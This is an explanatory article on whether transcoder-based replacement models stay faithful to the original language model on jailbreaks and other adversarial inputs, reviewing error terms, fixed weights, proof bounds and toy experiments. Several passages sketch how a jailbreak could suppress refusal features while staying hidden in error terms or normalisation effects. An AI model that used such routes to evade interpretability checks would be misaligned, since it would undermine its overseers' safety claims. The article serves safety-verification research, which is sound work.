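# Do transcoder replacement models stay faithful to the original model on adversarial inputs?

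## Replacement models and claims about every input

A replacement model is a copy of a language model in which simpler, more readable components replace some of the original layers. Researchers build these copies for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by working out its internal computation. The new components are usually transcoders, which researchers train on large amounts of ordinary text to closely approximate the outputs of the layers they replace. Researchers then study the replacement model, R, as a proxy for the original model, M.

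Anyone with access to M can check the proxy on ordinary text by running M and R side by side. But safety questions often concern inputs that look nothing like ordinary text. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, and it may consist of elaborate role-play, scrambled spelling or a string of characters found by an optimisation program. Jailbreaks are one kind of adversarial input, meaning an input that somebody chose or optimised to cause a particular failure. The claim that no prompt will make a model help with a nerve agent is a worst-case claim, which has to hold for every allowed input, and no sample of web text contains every allowed input. If R and M differ on jailbreaks, an explanation taken from R can be true of R but false of M on the prompts the claim was about.

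### The layer that a transcoder replaces

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP then takes each token's vector separately, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by another matrix to produce a vector of the original length.

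Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so the MLP step is

x_after = x + MLP(x)

where x is the token's vector just before the MLP. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts so far, which means that one can split it back into those contributions by plain addition. Much of what follows rests on that fact.

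Listing which neurons fired on a prompt explains little, because a single neuron tends to fire on many unrelated things. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), this is likely because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

### Transcoders and sparse autoencoders

A transcoder is a much wider layer that imitates the MLP while using only a few of its units at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the design its first thorough study. In slightly simplified notation it computes

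z(x) = ReLU(Ex + b)

T(x) = Dz(x) + c

The matrix E is the encoder, with one row for each unit, or feature. The product Ex measures how strongly the incoming vector points along each row. The transcoder adds the constants b, and the ReLU function then sets every negative result to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. The resulting values are the features' activations. The matrix D is the decoder, with one column for each feature. The transcoder scales each active feature's column by its activation, adds the scaled columns and a constant vector c, and outputs the sum as its prediction of the MLP's output. The layer can be very wide. The Qwen-3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as Polish surnames or semicolons inside citations.

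Training leaves M untouched and adjusts only the transcoder, so as to make this loss small:

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared prediction error. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the activations, which pushes the transcoder to explain each token with few features. Raising λ lowers the L0, the average number of features active at once, but usually makes the predictions less accurate. (Some variants keep only the largest few activations and need no penalty.) Training averages the loss over vectors x that come from M as it processes an ordinary text corpus. An input unlike anything in the corpus therefore has almost no influence on the fit, and the average loss can be low even when the errors on rare inputs are large.

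The standard quality checks use the same kind of text. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one MLP layer with a transcoder and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token over 3.2 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They tested GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They also examined 50 randomly chosen transcoder features without knowing which method had produced them, and found an interpretable pattern in 41.

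The baseline was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE has the same kind of encoder, decoder and penalty as a transcoder, but it is trained to reproduce its input vector x, whereas a transcoder is trained to predict MLP(x). Given the sentence "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might break up the vector at "me" into a personal-pronoun feature, an indirect-object feature and a feature for playing sports. These features describe what the model represents at that point, but not how the next MLP transforms it. SAEs did about as well as transcoders on interpretability (38 of 50 features) and equally well or worse on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, although the learning rate had been tuned for the transcoders.

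This difference matters for adversarial inputs. An SAE that fails on such an input describes a vector inaccurately, whereas a transcoder that fails approximates a function inaccurately, and its error affects every later layer of R. Much of the evidence on adversarial inputs comes from SAEs and applies to transcoders only by analogy.

Transcoders come in two main designs. The one described so far is the per-layer transcoder (PLT), whose features write only to the output of the layer they replace. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used the other, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For example, the predicted MLP output at layer 5 is the sum of what the features at layers 1 to 5 write there. CLT training fits all layers jointly, with a loss that sums the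 prediction errors over the layers and adds a sparsity penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders (PLTs). On a prompt asking which country Copenhagen is in, PLTs produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the CLT had features at the first layer only. But CLTs take a lot of compute, because every pair of an earlier and a later layer needs its own decoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts the compute for a set of CLTs for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 at about 3,844 hours on H100 graphics processors.

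### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model R is M with every MLP swapped for its transcoder. Attention runs as usual on the vectors that reach it. Each transcoder was trained on vectors produced by M, but in R it receives vectors that earlier transcoders have slightly distorted. These inputs are off-distribution, so errors can compound from layer to layer, even on harmless prompts.

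The loss of accuracy is large. The biggest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. Yet when the CLT replaced all the MLPs at once, R's most likely next token agreed with M's on only 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test was somewhat harder than running text, because it kept only tokens that M predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. But the prompts resembled M's training data, and nobody had designed them to make R fail. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes *reconstruction*, which is how well a transcoder approximates its own MLP's output, from *replacement*, which is how well the whole of R approximates M. Replacement can be measured by how often the two models' top tokens agree or by the divergence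 between their predicted probabilities. A claim about M's behaviour needs good replacement, which good reconstruction does not guarantee.

Because R drifts so far, researchers who want to explain M's answer to one particular prompt use a corrected version, the local replacement model. They build it as follows:

1. They run M on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one), the denominators of its normalisation steps, and the output of every MLP.
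2. They put the transcoders in place of the MLPs, and hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed at the recorded values.
3. At every layer and token they add an error term, MLP(x) − T(x), which is the part of the true output that the transcoder missed.

The result reproduces M's activations and output exactly, by construction. A badly fitted transcoder would also produce an exact match, with larger error terms, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The match also doesn't extend to other prompts, because the error terms are specific to this one. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

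An attribution graph, the diagram that researchers publish when they "trace a circuit", describes this local replacement model. It does not describe R running on its own, and it describes M only to the extent that the local model works the same way. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Its edges give the direct effect of one node on another. With attention and normalisation frozen, those effects are linear, so the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges. But because attention is frozen, the graph cannot show why the model attended where it did. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph shows the effects of whatever M computed in the part that the transcoder missed, but not its causes.

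On unusual prompts, error nodes can dominate the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware that hunts for passwords, written with jumbled letters and capitals as an attempted jailbreak, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the inputs to the active refusal features. They thought this unsurprising for a prompt so far from typical text. This is a single example, and the failure was visible in the graph. But researchers can compute error terms only for prompts they have already run, and a worst-case claim must also cover prompts nobody has tried.

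### The factor that stays the same on every prompt

A graph for one prompt cannot support a claim about all prompts. Algebra by Dunefsky and colleagues raised the hope of supporting such a claim.

Take a feature j in some later layer. Leaving out its constant, and supposing it is active, its activation is eⱼ · x, where eⱼ is its row of the encoder and x is the residual stream at that point. The residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so the share of j's activation that comes directly from an earlier MLP is eⱼ · MLP(x′), with x′ the vector that entered that earlier MLP. Now put the transcoder in the MLP's place. Its output is a sum of decoder columns dᵢ, each scaled by the activation zᵢ(x′) of its feature, and so the contribution of a single earlier feature i to feature j is

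zᵢ(x′) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ(x′) changes from prompt to prompt, but the product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed because it depends only on the trained weights. If the product is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 4, feature i adds 2 to feature j's input. If feature i is inactive, it adds nothing, but the product is still 0.5. These fixed products are R's input-invariant weights. SAEs provide no such weights between features on either side of an MLP, because those features are connected through the real MLP, whose response to a small change depends on the rest of the prompt.

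Dunefsky and colleagues explain the appeal with an example about surnames. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames makes a later feature fire. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether there are prompts on which the Polish-surname feature fires and the later one doesn't. Experiments on single prompts could continue indefinitely without settling these questions, whereas a table of fixed weights lists every direct connection into the later feature, including connections that no test prompt has used.

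They tested the idea in "blind" case studies, working out what a GPT-2 small feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. In one, they combined the fixed weights with activations from hidden prompts and traced a feature's inputs to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly did include such semicolons. Ameisen and colleagues report a result more relevant to safety. They found that the fixed weights into Claude 3.5 Haiku's "harmful requests" features came from features for various specific kinds of harm. If the weights showed every route by which a request can register as harmful, they might also show which harmful requests the model would fail to recognize.

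The derivation, however, replaces the MLP with T on the assumption that the transcoder is a good enough approximation. Without that assumption, MLP(x′) = T(x′) + ε(x′), where ε is the transcoder's error, and feature j receives an extra eⱼ · ε(x′) from the real MLP. This term depends on the prompt and has no fixed weight. It may be small on web text, but on a jailbreak it could be the largest term in the sum without changing the table of weights. The weights hold for all inputs to R, but how far they hold for M depends on ε, which researchers have measured on ordinary text.

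The claim is narrower still because the fixed product covers only the direct path from one feature to another at the same token. Influence between tokens is also multiplied by an attention score, which the prompt determines and these methods take as given. Little of a jailbreak that worked by redirecting attention would show up in the fixed weights.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe a practical problem they call interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has a nonzero weight between them, and that weight can be large even if the two features never fire together on ordinary text. This makes the raw weights hard to interpret. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model name a game had no clear link to games. To reduce interference, they multiply each weight by a statistic of how often and how strongly the two features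 fire together on a text sample. Many more of the connections then make sense, but the adjusted weights depend on ordinary text, which the raw weights were meant to avoid. A pair that never fires together in the sample scores zero, whatever its raw weight, so the adjusted table would omit a connection that an attacker could use by finding a prompt that activates both features.

Interference is easier to handle when the inputs are few enough to list. Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 gives only 10,000 possible prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues could restrict the table to features that fire on some of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Possible jailbreaks can't be listed this way.

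### Same answers by a different route

Suppose two computer programs sort exam marks. The first compares marks in pairs and swaps any that are out of order. The second has a row of slots numbered 0 to 100, puts each mark in its slot and reads the row from left to right. For marks from 0 to 100, both return the same sorted list, so a tester who saw only the lists would call the programs equivalent. But if both are stopped halfway, the first holds a partly ordered list and the second holds a partly filled row of slots. And if a teacher awards 104 for extra credit, the first program still works, while the second has no slot for the mark.

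Output matching means that R and M give the same activations or the same next-token predictions on the inputs that somebody tested. Mechanistic faithfulness means that R reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as M. Training rewards only output matching, one layer at a time. Ameisen and colleagues write that even a CLT with zero error on its training distribution might therefore have learned a fundamentally different function from M's and have large errors on other inputs. They hope that training on a broad corpus and matching M at every layer, not just in its final output, make this less likely. Both are sensible reasons for optimism, but neither is a guarantee. Researchers have found that a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism in toy networks whose workings are known in advance.

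The Copenhagen prompt illustrates how a divergence might arise in a real model. In the graph from PLTs, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through the later layers. The CLT's graph shows none of this, because a CLT feature writes directly to all the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that if M does contain that loop, the CLT is unfaithful to it, however well it predicts the MLP outputs. Testing this requires an intervention, such as suppressing a feature partway through the computation and checking whether the later effects in M match those in the local replacement model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* similarly requires that a perturbation have the same effect in R as a whole as it does in M.

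Matching M's outputs on ordinary text is not enough to support a worst-case claim, which also covers other inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness would help more, because a copy that follows M's steps has some reason to keep following them on a strange prompt, just as two programs that both compare pairs would both handle the 104. But researchers also test faithfulness on a finite set of prompts, and on a jailbreak M may use steps that it hardly ever uses on web text, so a transcoder would have had little chance to learn them.

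A replacement model that fits ordinary text well may not stay faithful on jailbreaks, which a claim about every input must also cover. Barez and colleagues judge that researchers have not adequately evaluated how faithful CLTs remain on adversarial inputs, or on other inputs that differ from the training text. The existing evidence comes from mathematics, toy networks and experiments on real models, and much of it tests something slightly different from a full replacement model on a jailbreak.

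## What a proof about all inputs would need

Anyone who wants to carry a safety claim over from R to M needs two premises, one about R alone and one about how far apart the two models can get. Suppose that a grading program scores every response for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a score above 0.5 counts as unsafe. Let h_R(x) and h_M(x) be the scores of the two models' responses to a prompt x, and let m be a safety margin. The argument is then:

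- R is safe with room to spare: h_R(x) ≤ 0.5 − m for every allowed prompt x.
- R tracks M: h_R(x) and h_M(x) differ by at most m for every allowed prompt x.
- Therefore M is safe: h_M(x) ≤ h_R(x) + m ≤ 0.5 for every allowed prompt x.

With a margin of 0.1, R must never score above 0.4, and the scores of R and M must never differ by more than 0.1. The argument is valid, but a single jailbreak on which R refuses (a score of 0) and M complies (a score of 1) makes the second premise, tracking, false.

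The tracking premise is only about outputs. If R's score stayed within 0.1 of M's on every prompt, the conclusion would follow even if R computed its score in entirely different steps. Mechanistic faithfulness matters here only as a reason to expect R to keep tracking M on untested prompts.

The tracking premise is also stronger than it needs to be. R and M can disagree without undermining the proof where R is the more harmful model, or where R's score is so low that M's would still be under 0.5. But to rely on these exceptions, a researcher would have to know which prompts they cover, and that requires another claim about M on all prompts.

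It is also hard to prove that R is safe. R has far more units than M, so testing it on every prompt is no more feasible than testing M. Its advantage would have to come from its readable features, which might let a researcher reason about a whole class of prompts at once. For example, a researcher might show that any prompt that strongly activates a "harmful requests" feature leads to a refusal.

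### What tests on ordinary text can support

Researchers train transcoders to minimise an average loss, and usually check them with averages over held-out text from the same source as the training text. These averages support a weaker tracking premise, that the replacement model R rarely disagrees with the original model M on prompts from that source. An average error of 0.001 could mean an error of 0.001 on every prompt, or an error of 1 on one prompt in a thousand and none on the rest.

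Imagine an unrealistically good test result, in which R and M choose the same next token at all of 10 million held-out positions. If the true rate of disagreement were p and the positions were independent draws, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be

(1 − p)^10,000,000

If the replacement model disagreed with the original on about 3 in 10 million tokens, a test of 10 million independent tokens would have a 5 per cent chance of finding no disagreements. A test that finds none therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the disagreement rate on the tested distribution is at most about 3 in 10 million. In general, n trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/n. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, so the true guarantee would be somewhat weaker. Even the best cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained comes nowhere near a disagreement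 rate this low.

A rate of 3 in 10 million would still allow 300,000 disagreements in a trillion tokens. The larger problem is that the bound applies only to the distribution that produced the test tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, and web text contains a tiny fraction of them. R and M could disagree on nearly all the others without affecting the test. Adding known jailbreaks to the test set would give a similar bound for prompts drawn from the same collection, but an attacker can invent a new kind of jailbreak after the test.

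A finite number of tests can cover infinitely many inputs only if something else is known, such as a limit on how fast the two models' disagreement can grow with distance from a tested input. Such a limit can be expressed as a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, two vectors that enter it 0.01 apart come out at most 0.02 apart.

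### How small errors grow from layer to layer

Lipschitz constants make it possible to bound the error of R as a whole from the errors of its separate layers. Let E(l) be the largest possible distance between the residual streams of M and R after layer l. This distance has two sources. The streams were already up to E(l − 1) apart when they entered the layer, and M's layer can stretch that gap by its Lipschitz constant K. The transcoder then adds an error of its own, at most e. Together,

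E(l) ≤ K × E(l − 1) + e

Suppose that e is 0.01 and K is 2 at each of 12 layers. The bound is 0.01 after the first layer, then 0.03, 0.07, 0.15 and so on, roughly doubling each time. At the output it is

0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2048) = 0.01 × 4095 = 40.95

If the residual stream vector has a length of 10, a bound of 40.95 rules out almost nothing, even though every layer is accurate to within 0.01. The bound allows R's vector to point in the opposite direction from M's. Reducing the final bound to 0.1 would require each transcoder's error to be below 0.000025.

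The bound depends heavily on K and the number of layers. With no stretching (K = 1), the errors add up to 0.12, and with K = 1.1 the bound is about 0.21. With K = 2 and 18 layers instead of 12, it is over 2,600.

These figures describe the worst case. In practice, the errors of different layers point in different directions and partly cancel, and few inputs make a layer amplify a gap by the full factor. But a proof about every input cannot rely on what usually happens. An attacker who searches for prompts on which R and M disagree is in effect searching for the ones on which the errors line up.

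The value of e must also be the worst-case error over every vector that could reach the transcoder, and in this recursion those are the distorted vectors that R produces. One could instead measure the error on M's vectors, which are closer to the training data, but then K would have to be the Lipschitz constant of R's layer, and many transcoders have no such constant. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, for example, use an activation function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then jumps to the input's full value. Two almost identical vectors on either side of the threshold can therefore produce clearly different outputs.

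*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a recursion of the same form for crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. With current crosscoders, the error terms are too large for the recursion to give a useful bound on a full model.

### What the error terms can hide

The local replacement model does not avoid these difficulties. It matches M exactly, even on a jailbreak, because its error terms guarantee the match however bad the transcoders are. If the transcoders always output zero, the error terms would equal the MLPs' entire outputs, and the local replacement model would still match M.

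Suppose a jailbreak works because an odd string of characters causes one MLP to write a vector that cancels the model's refusal signal. Nothing like the string occurred in the transcoder's training text, so T(x) omits the cancelling vector and the error term contains all of it. The local replacement model complies with the request, as M does, and its attribution graph shows an error node switching off the refusal but cannot show what caused this. R has no error terms, so it would refuse. The tracking premise is therefore false on this prompt, even though the local replacement model is exact.

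Researchers cannot repair the replacement model R by giving it the correct error term on every prompt. Computing the error term at x requires computing MLP(x), so a replacement model with all the correct error terms contains the whole original model M. Proving that such a model is safe therefore means solving the original problem of proving that M is safe.

Large error terms, like those on the jumbled malware request, are a useful warning. Small error terms on a jailbreak give some reassurance about that one prompt, but later layers may be very sensitive to a small error in a particular direction.

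### What the fixed weights establish

The input-invariant weights that Dunefsky and colleagues derived are exact for the replacement model on every prompt, but they describe the original model only where the replacement model tracks it. They could therefore help to show that the replacement model is safe, but they are not evidence that it tracks the original model.

Even within R, the weights alone do not determine how strongly one feature affects another, because normalisation, like attention, depends on the prompt. Before each attention or MLP step, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so the same contribution from an earlier feature has half the effect when the stream is twice as large. In principle, an attacker could keep a refusal feature below its threshold by adding text that enlarges the residual stream, without changing any of the contributions that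 normally activate it.

Attribution graphs take attention and normalisation into account by freezing them, but the resulting connection strengths hold for one prompt only.

Two recent tools show how much can be learned from the weights, and where researchers still need to run the model. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, introduced WeightLens and CircuitLens, which generate descriptions of transcoder features automatically. WeightLens works mainly from the weights, in three steps:

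1. It compares a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the tokens whose match is an extreme outlier (at least 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2, and 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B).
2. It looks for earlier features with unusually strong fixed weights into this one (3 standard deviations or more) and adds the tokens that describe them to the list of candidates.
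3. It runs the candidate tokens through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature.

For features that respond to particular tokens in any context, the descriptions were at least as good as those from methods that need a large dataset and a second language model to write the explanations. But many features depend on context, and a connection with a strong weight does not always hold when the model processes real text, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues added the third step.

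The outlier rule suits descriptions better than proofs. A worst-case bound has to include weak connections because many of them can act together. If a prompt activates 50 features at a strength of 2, and each has a weight of only 0.1 into a later feature, they add 10 to that feature's input, yet WeightLens might discard all 50 connections as noise.

CircuitLens deals with features that depend on context. It samples 100 texts on which a feature fires, from weak to strong activations, and finds which attention heads and earlier features contributed in each. It drops any contributor that appears in too small a fraction of the texts, then groups the texts by the contributors they share, so that a feature with several roles gets a description of each. This is a reasonable way to find a feature's normal roles, but contributors that activate the feature only in a jailbreak would probably be missing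 from the sample, and if they appeared in one text, the filter would remove them.

Connections between features that never fire together on ordinary text are even harder to handle. Such a connection might be an accident of R's training, or M might respond in the same way if some prompt did activate both features, and we can't tell which from ordinary text. Adjusting the weights for how often features fire together doesn't help, because it drops these connections. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also note that the adjusted weights often differ greatly from the raw ones. A proof would have to show that no allowed prompt can activate both features, or count the connection at full strength. With millions of features, counting all such connections would make the bound very loose.

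### Proofs for small transformers

Researchers have proved how well some very small models perform over all their possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single layer with one attention head and no MLP, so the work did not involve transcoders. They could run each model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and found an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. They then asked how much of this accuracy they could prove with far less computation by using an explanation of how the models work.

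The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Since the largest number gets most of the attention, the model usually outputs that number.

To turn the explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy from a model's weights. Because the model's computation splits into separate paths, a model that is correct on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers must also be correct on related inputs with four. One program uses this to check fewer cases. Faster programs also use the finding that attention depends mostly on the size of the number attended to, which lets them treat many small numbers as a single case. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the researchers assume the missing part takes its most damaging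 value, which they call a pessimal ablation.

| Proof | Understanding used | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | The full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

Proofs that needed less computation gave weaker guarantees, and the guarantees depended heavily on details of the method. Without one algebraic trick for adding two uncertain quantities, the sub-cubic guarantee fell from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent. Some programs that used a cruder bound on the error of their approximations guaranteed an accuracy of only about 3 in a million, although the models were almost always right.

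Some of the proofs replace the matrix that controls attention with a much simpler one that represents only the size of the numbers. The closer a model's real matrix was to the simple one, and so the more faithful the explanation, the better the guarantee was, even for proofs of the same length. This supports the idea that a faithful explanation should make proofs about a model easier.

A guaranteed accuracy of 95.31 per cent is weaker than it looks for adversarial inputs, because it leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unaccounted for and an attacker needs only one. The most serious obstacle was the growth of unexplained error. The attention matrix is a product of smaller matrices, and the researchers could approximate each of them with little error. But when they assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude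 larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. This happened inside one attention head, whereas R may have dozens of layers.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a neural network fail to build up. If they are right, a better account of the features would not solve the problem, because the part that weakens the bound has no structure to describe. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of worst cases. A guarantee about jailbreaks would then no longer cover every input.

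### Certified bounds since 2025

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations produced by any method. Researchers convert an explanation into a guaranteed bound, then check how tight the bound is and how much compute the proof requires. Until recently, they had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task, but *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder.

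A large part of the error in that procedure comes from features that feed into the same MLP neuron. A neuron is nonlinear, so its response to two features together is not the sum of its responses to each. If one feature accounted for nearly all of a neuron's input, a proof could consider features one at a time instead of in every combination. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature accounted for 30 per cent of a neuron's total feature input on average. A training penalty raised this to 60 per cent with almost no drop in accuracy, and to 92 per cent with a 25 per cent higher reconstruction loss. The resulting bounds were informative for a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model. These crosscoders reconstruct activations, and nobody has shown that the penalty would work as well for transcoders.

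In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved something very close to the tracking premise, but for vision models. They looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that do a task by themselves while the rest is held at constant values. They required a circuit's output to stay within a fixed distance δ of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region around some chosen images. They checked this with a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Circuits they had found by the usual method of testing sample images failed the check, and even minute changes to an image could break the agreement. But a circuit is a piece of the original network, so they did not have to bound the error of a newly trained approximation.

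Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded that error in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, including the first certified bounds on transcoders in a language model. They took sentences from Wikipedia and paraphrased them by replacing words with synonyms. For each sentence, they recorded GPT-2's residual stream at a chosen word under all the paraphrases and drew the smallest box that contained all the recorded vectors. A verifier then bounded the largest difference between MLP(x) and T(x), in any coordinate, for every vector x in the box. They also used an optimisation program to search the box for points where the difference was large. The true maximum lies between the largest difference found by this search and the verifier's bound.

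Ladner and Althoff obtained bounds for the transcoder at every layer of GPT-2, which shows that transcoder error can be certifiably bounded over a continuous set of inputs, but the bounds are discouraging. Transcoders generally had larger errors than SAEs, as expected given their harder task. The error bounds grew in later layers, and so did the errors that the search actually found, so the growth was not only due to loose bounds from the verifier. Ladner and Althoff judge the later layers arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

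Training directly against the error reduced it, although the experiments on this used SAEs. Adding a penalty on the whole set of possible errors, instead of the error at single points, cut the certified bound for the SAE at layer 6 by about 90 per cent, to a median of about 50. For comparison, the paraphrases moved the coordinates of the residual stream by about 0.7 at most in a typical sentence. The bound also grew quickly with the size of the box. When every coordinate could vary by 0.1 in either direction, the median bound was 320 for the original SAE and 95 for the retrained one. At 0.5, the figures were about 51,000 and 18,000. A box that contained an elaborate jailbreak would have to be far larger than one for synonyms.

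Each of these certificates also covers only one layer. The boxes are built from vectors that M produced, but the later transcoders in R receive distorted ones. To cover a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose checking that every possible output from one layer's box lies inside the next layer's box. Their current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five for the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2. Nobody has certified the tracking premise for a complete replacement model, even for synonyms.

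An alternative is to avoid approximation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for restructuring a model into simpler parts without changing the function it computes. The restructured model would agree with M on every input, including jailbreaks, so the tracking premise would hold with a margin of zero. It would be unclear whether people could understand the result, because an exact rewrite has to keep everything M does, including the computation that a transcoder leaves in its error term.

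## Toy networks whose true mechanism is known

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a real language model, so researchers use small networks they designed themselves to check directly whether a transcoder has copied a network's mechanism. In several such experiments, transcoders matched the network's outputs closely but got its mechanism partly or wholly wrong.

### A layer that computes absolute values

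Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. For the number in position i, the layer computes

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When xᵢ is 0.6, the first term is 0.6 and the second is 0, and when xᵢ is −0.6, the values swap. The layer therefore has two neurons for each position, and no position affects any other. A faithful transcoder would have a matching pair of features for each position.

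In the training data, each xᵢ was either 0 or, with a fixed probability, a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on this data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the right features. Olah then added one special input,

p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …, 0]

and repeated it so that it made up 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which contributes

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

to the output. Here p · x is the sum of the first three numbers in x, and λ and b are constants set by training. The feature fires when that sum is large, and it then writes p itself. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The transcoder also kept separate features for the first three positions, but their weights had shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

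The real layer processes the three 1s in p with three separate neurons, as it would in any other input, whereas the transcoder detects the whole pattern with one feature. This substitution lowers the loss because the output at p is still correct and fewer features are active. Using one feature instead of three on one input in 20 lowers the average L0 by 0.1.

A transcoder learns datapoint features that the real layer lacks only if an input recurs in its training data and the loss penalises active features. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether these features formed, so a strong penalty can make up for a low rate of repetition.

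To detect these features, Olah measured the length of each feature's output at p in the direction of p, then subtracted the largest amount the feature writes there to any one of the three positions. A feature that writes 1 to all three positions has a length of about 1.73 in that direction, so its memorisation score is 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. A normal feature that writes 1 to a single position has a length of about 0.58, which is less than 1, so it scores zero. Olah describes the measure as crude.

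A datapoint feature can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1 and b is 2. At p the sum is 3, the activation is 1, and the feature correctly writes 1 to each of the first three positions. But the input [3, 0, 0, …, 0] has the same sum, so the feature writes the same output. The true outputs in the second and third positions are 0, so the transcoder gets them wrong unless other features cancel the mistake. Tests on the training distribution would not reveal this error, because no input in that distribution contains a number larger than 1.

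Web text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and cookie notices. A language model may memorise some of them, and a datapoint feature in its transcoder for a memorised passage would be faithful. So when a feature fires on only one familiar passage, we cannot tell from the feature alone whether it reflects M's own memory or is a product of the transcoder's training.

Olah presents these results with low confidence and asks readers to treat them like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The toy network shows that a transcoder can learn a mechanism the original model lacks, but it does not show how often this happens in language models.

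*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar gap in a more realistic setting, a transformer built so that researchers know what its MLP computes. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01, but the vectors its features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the vectors the MLP uses, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a decoder similarity of 0.465. Training on the MLP's function seems to recover more of the mechanism than training on activations alone, but even with an error of 1 per cent, the transcoder's features pointed well away from the true ones on average.

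### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah proposes to reduce the problem by training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly.

Near p, each of the first three outputs of the absolute-value layer depends only on the matching input. That part of the Jacobian has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If a transcoder handles p with a datapoint feature alone, and λ is 1, all three rows are (1, 1, 1). The transcoder's outputs at p match the layer's, but a small increase in the first input raises all three of the transcoder's outputs.

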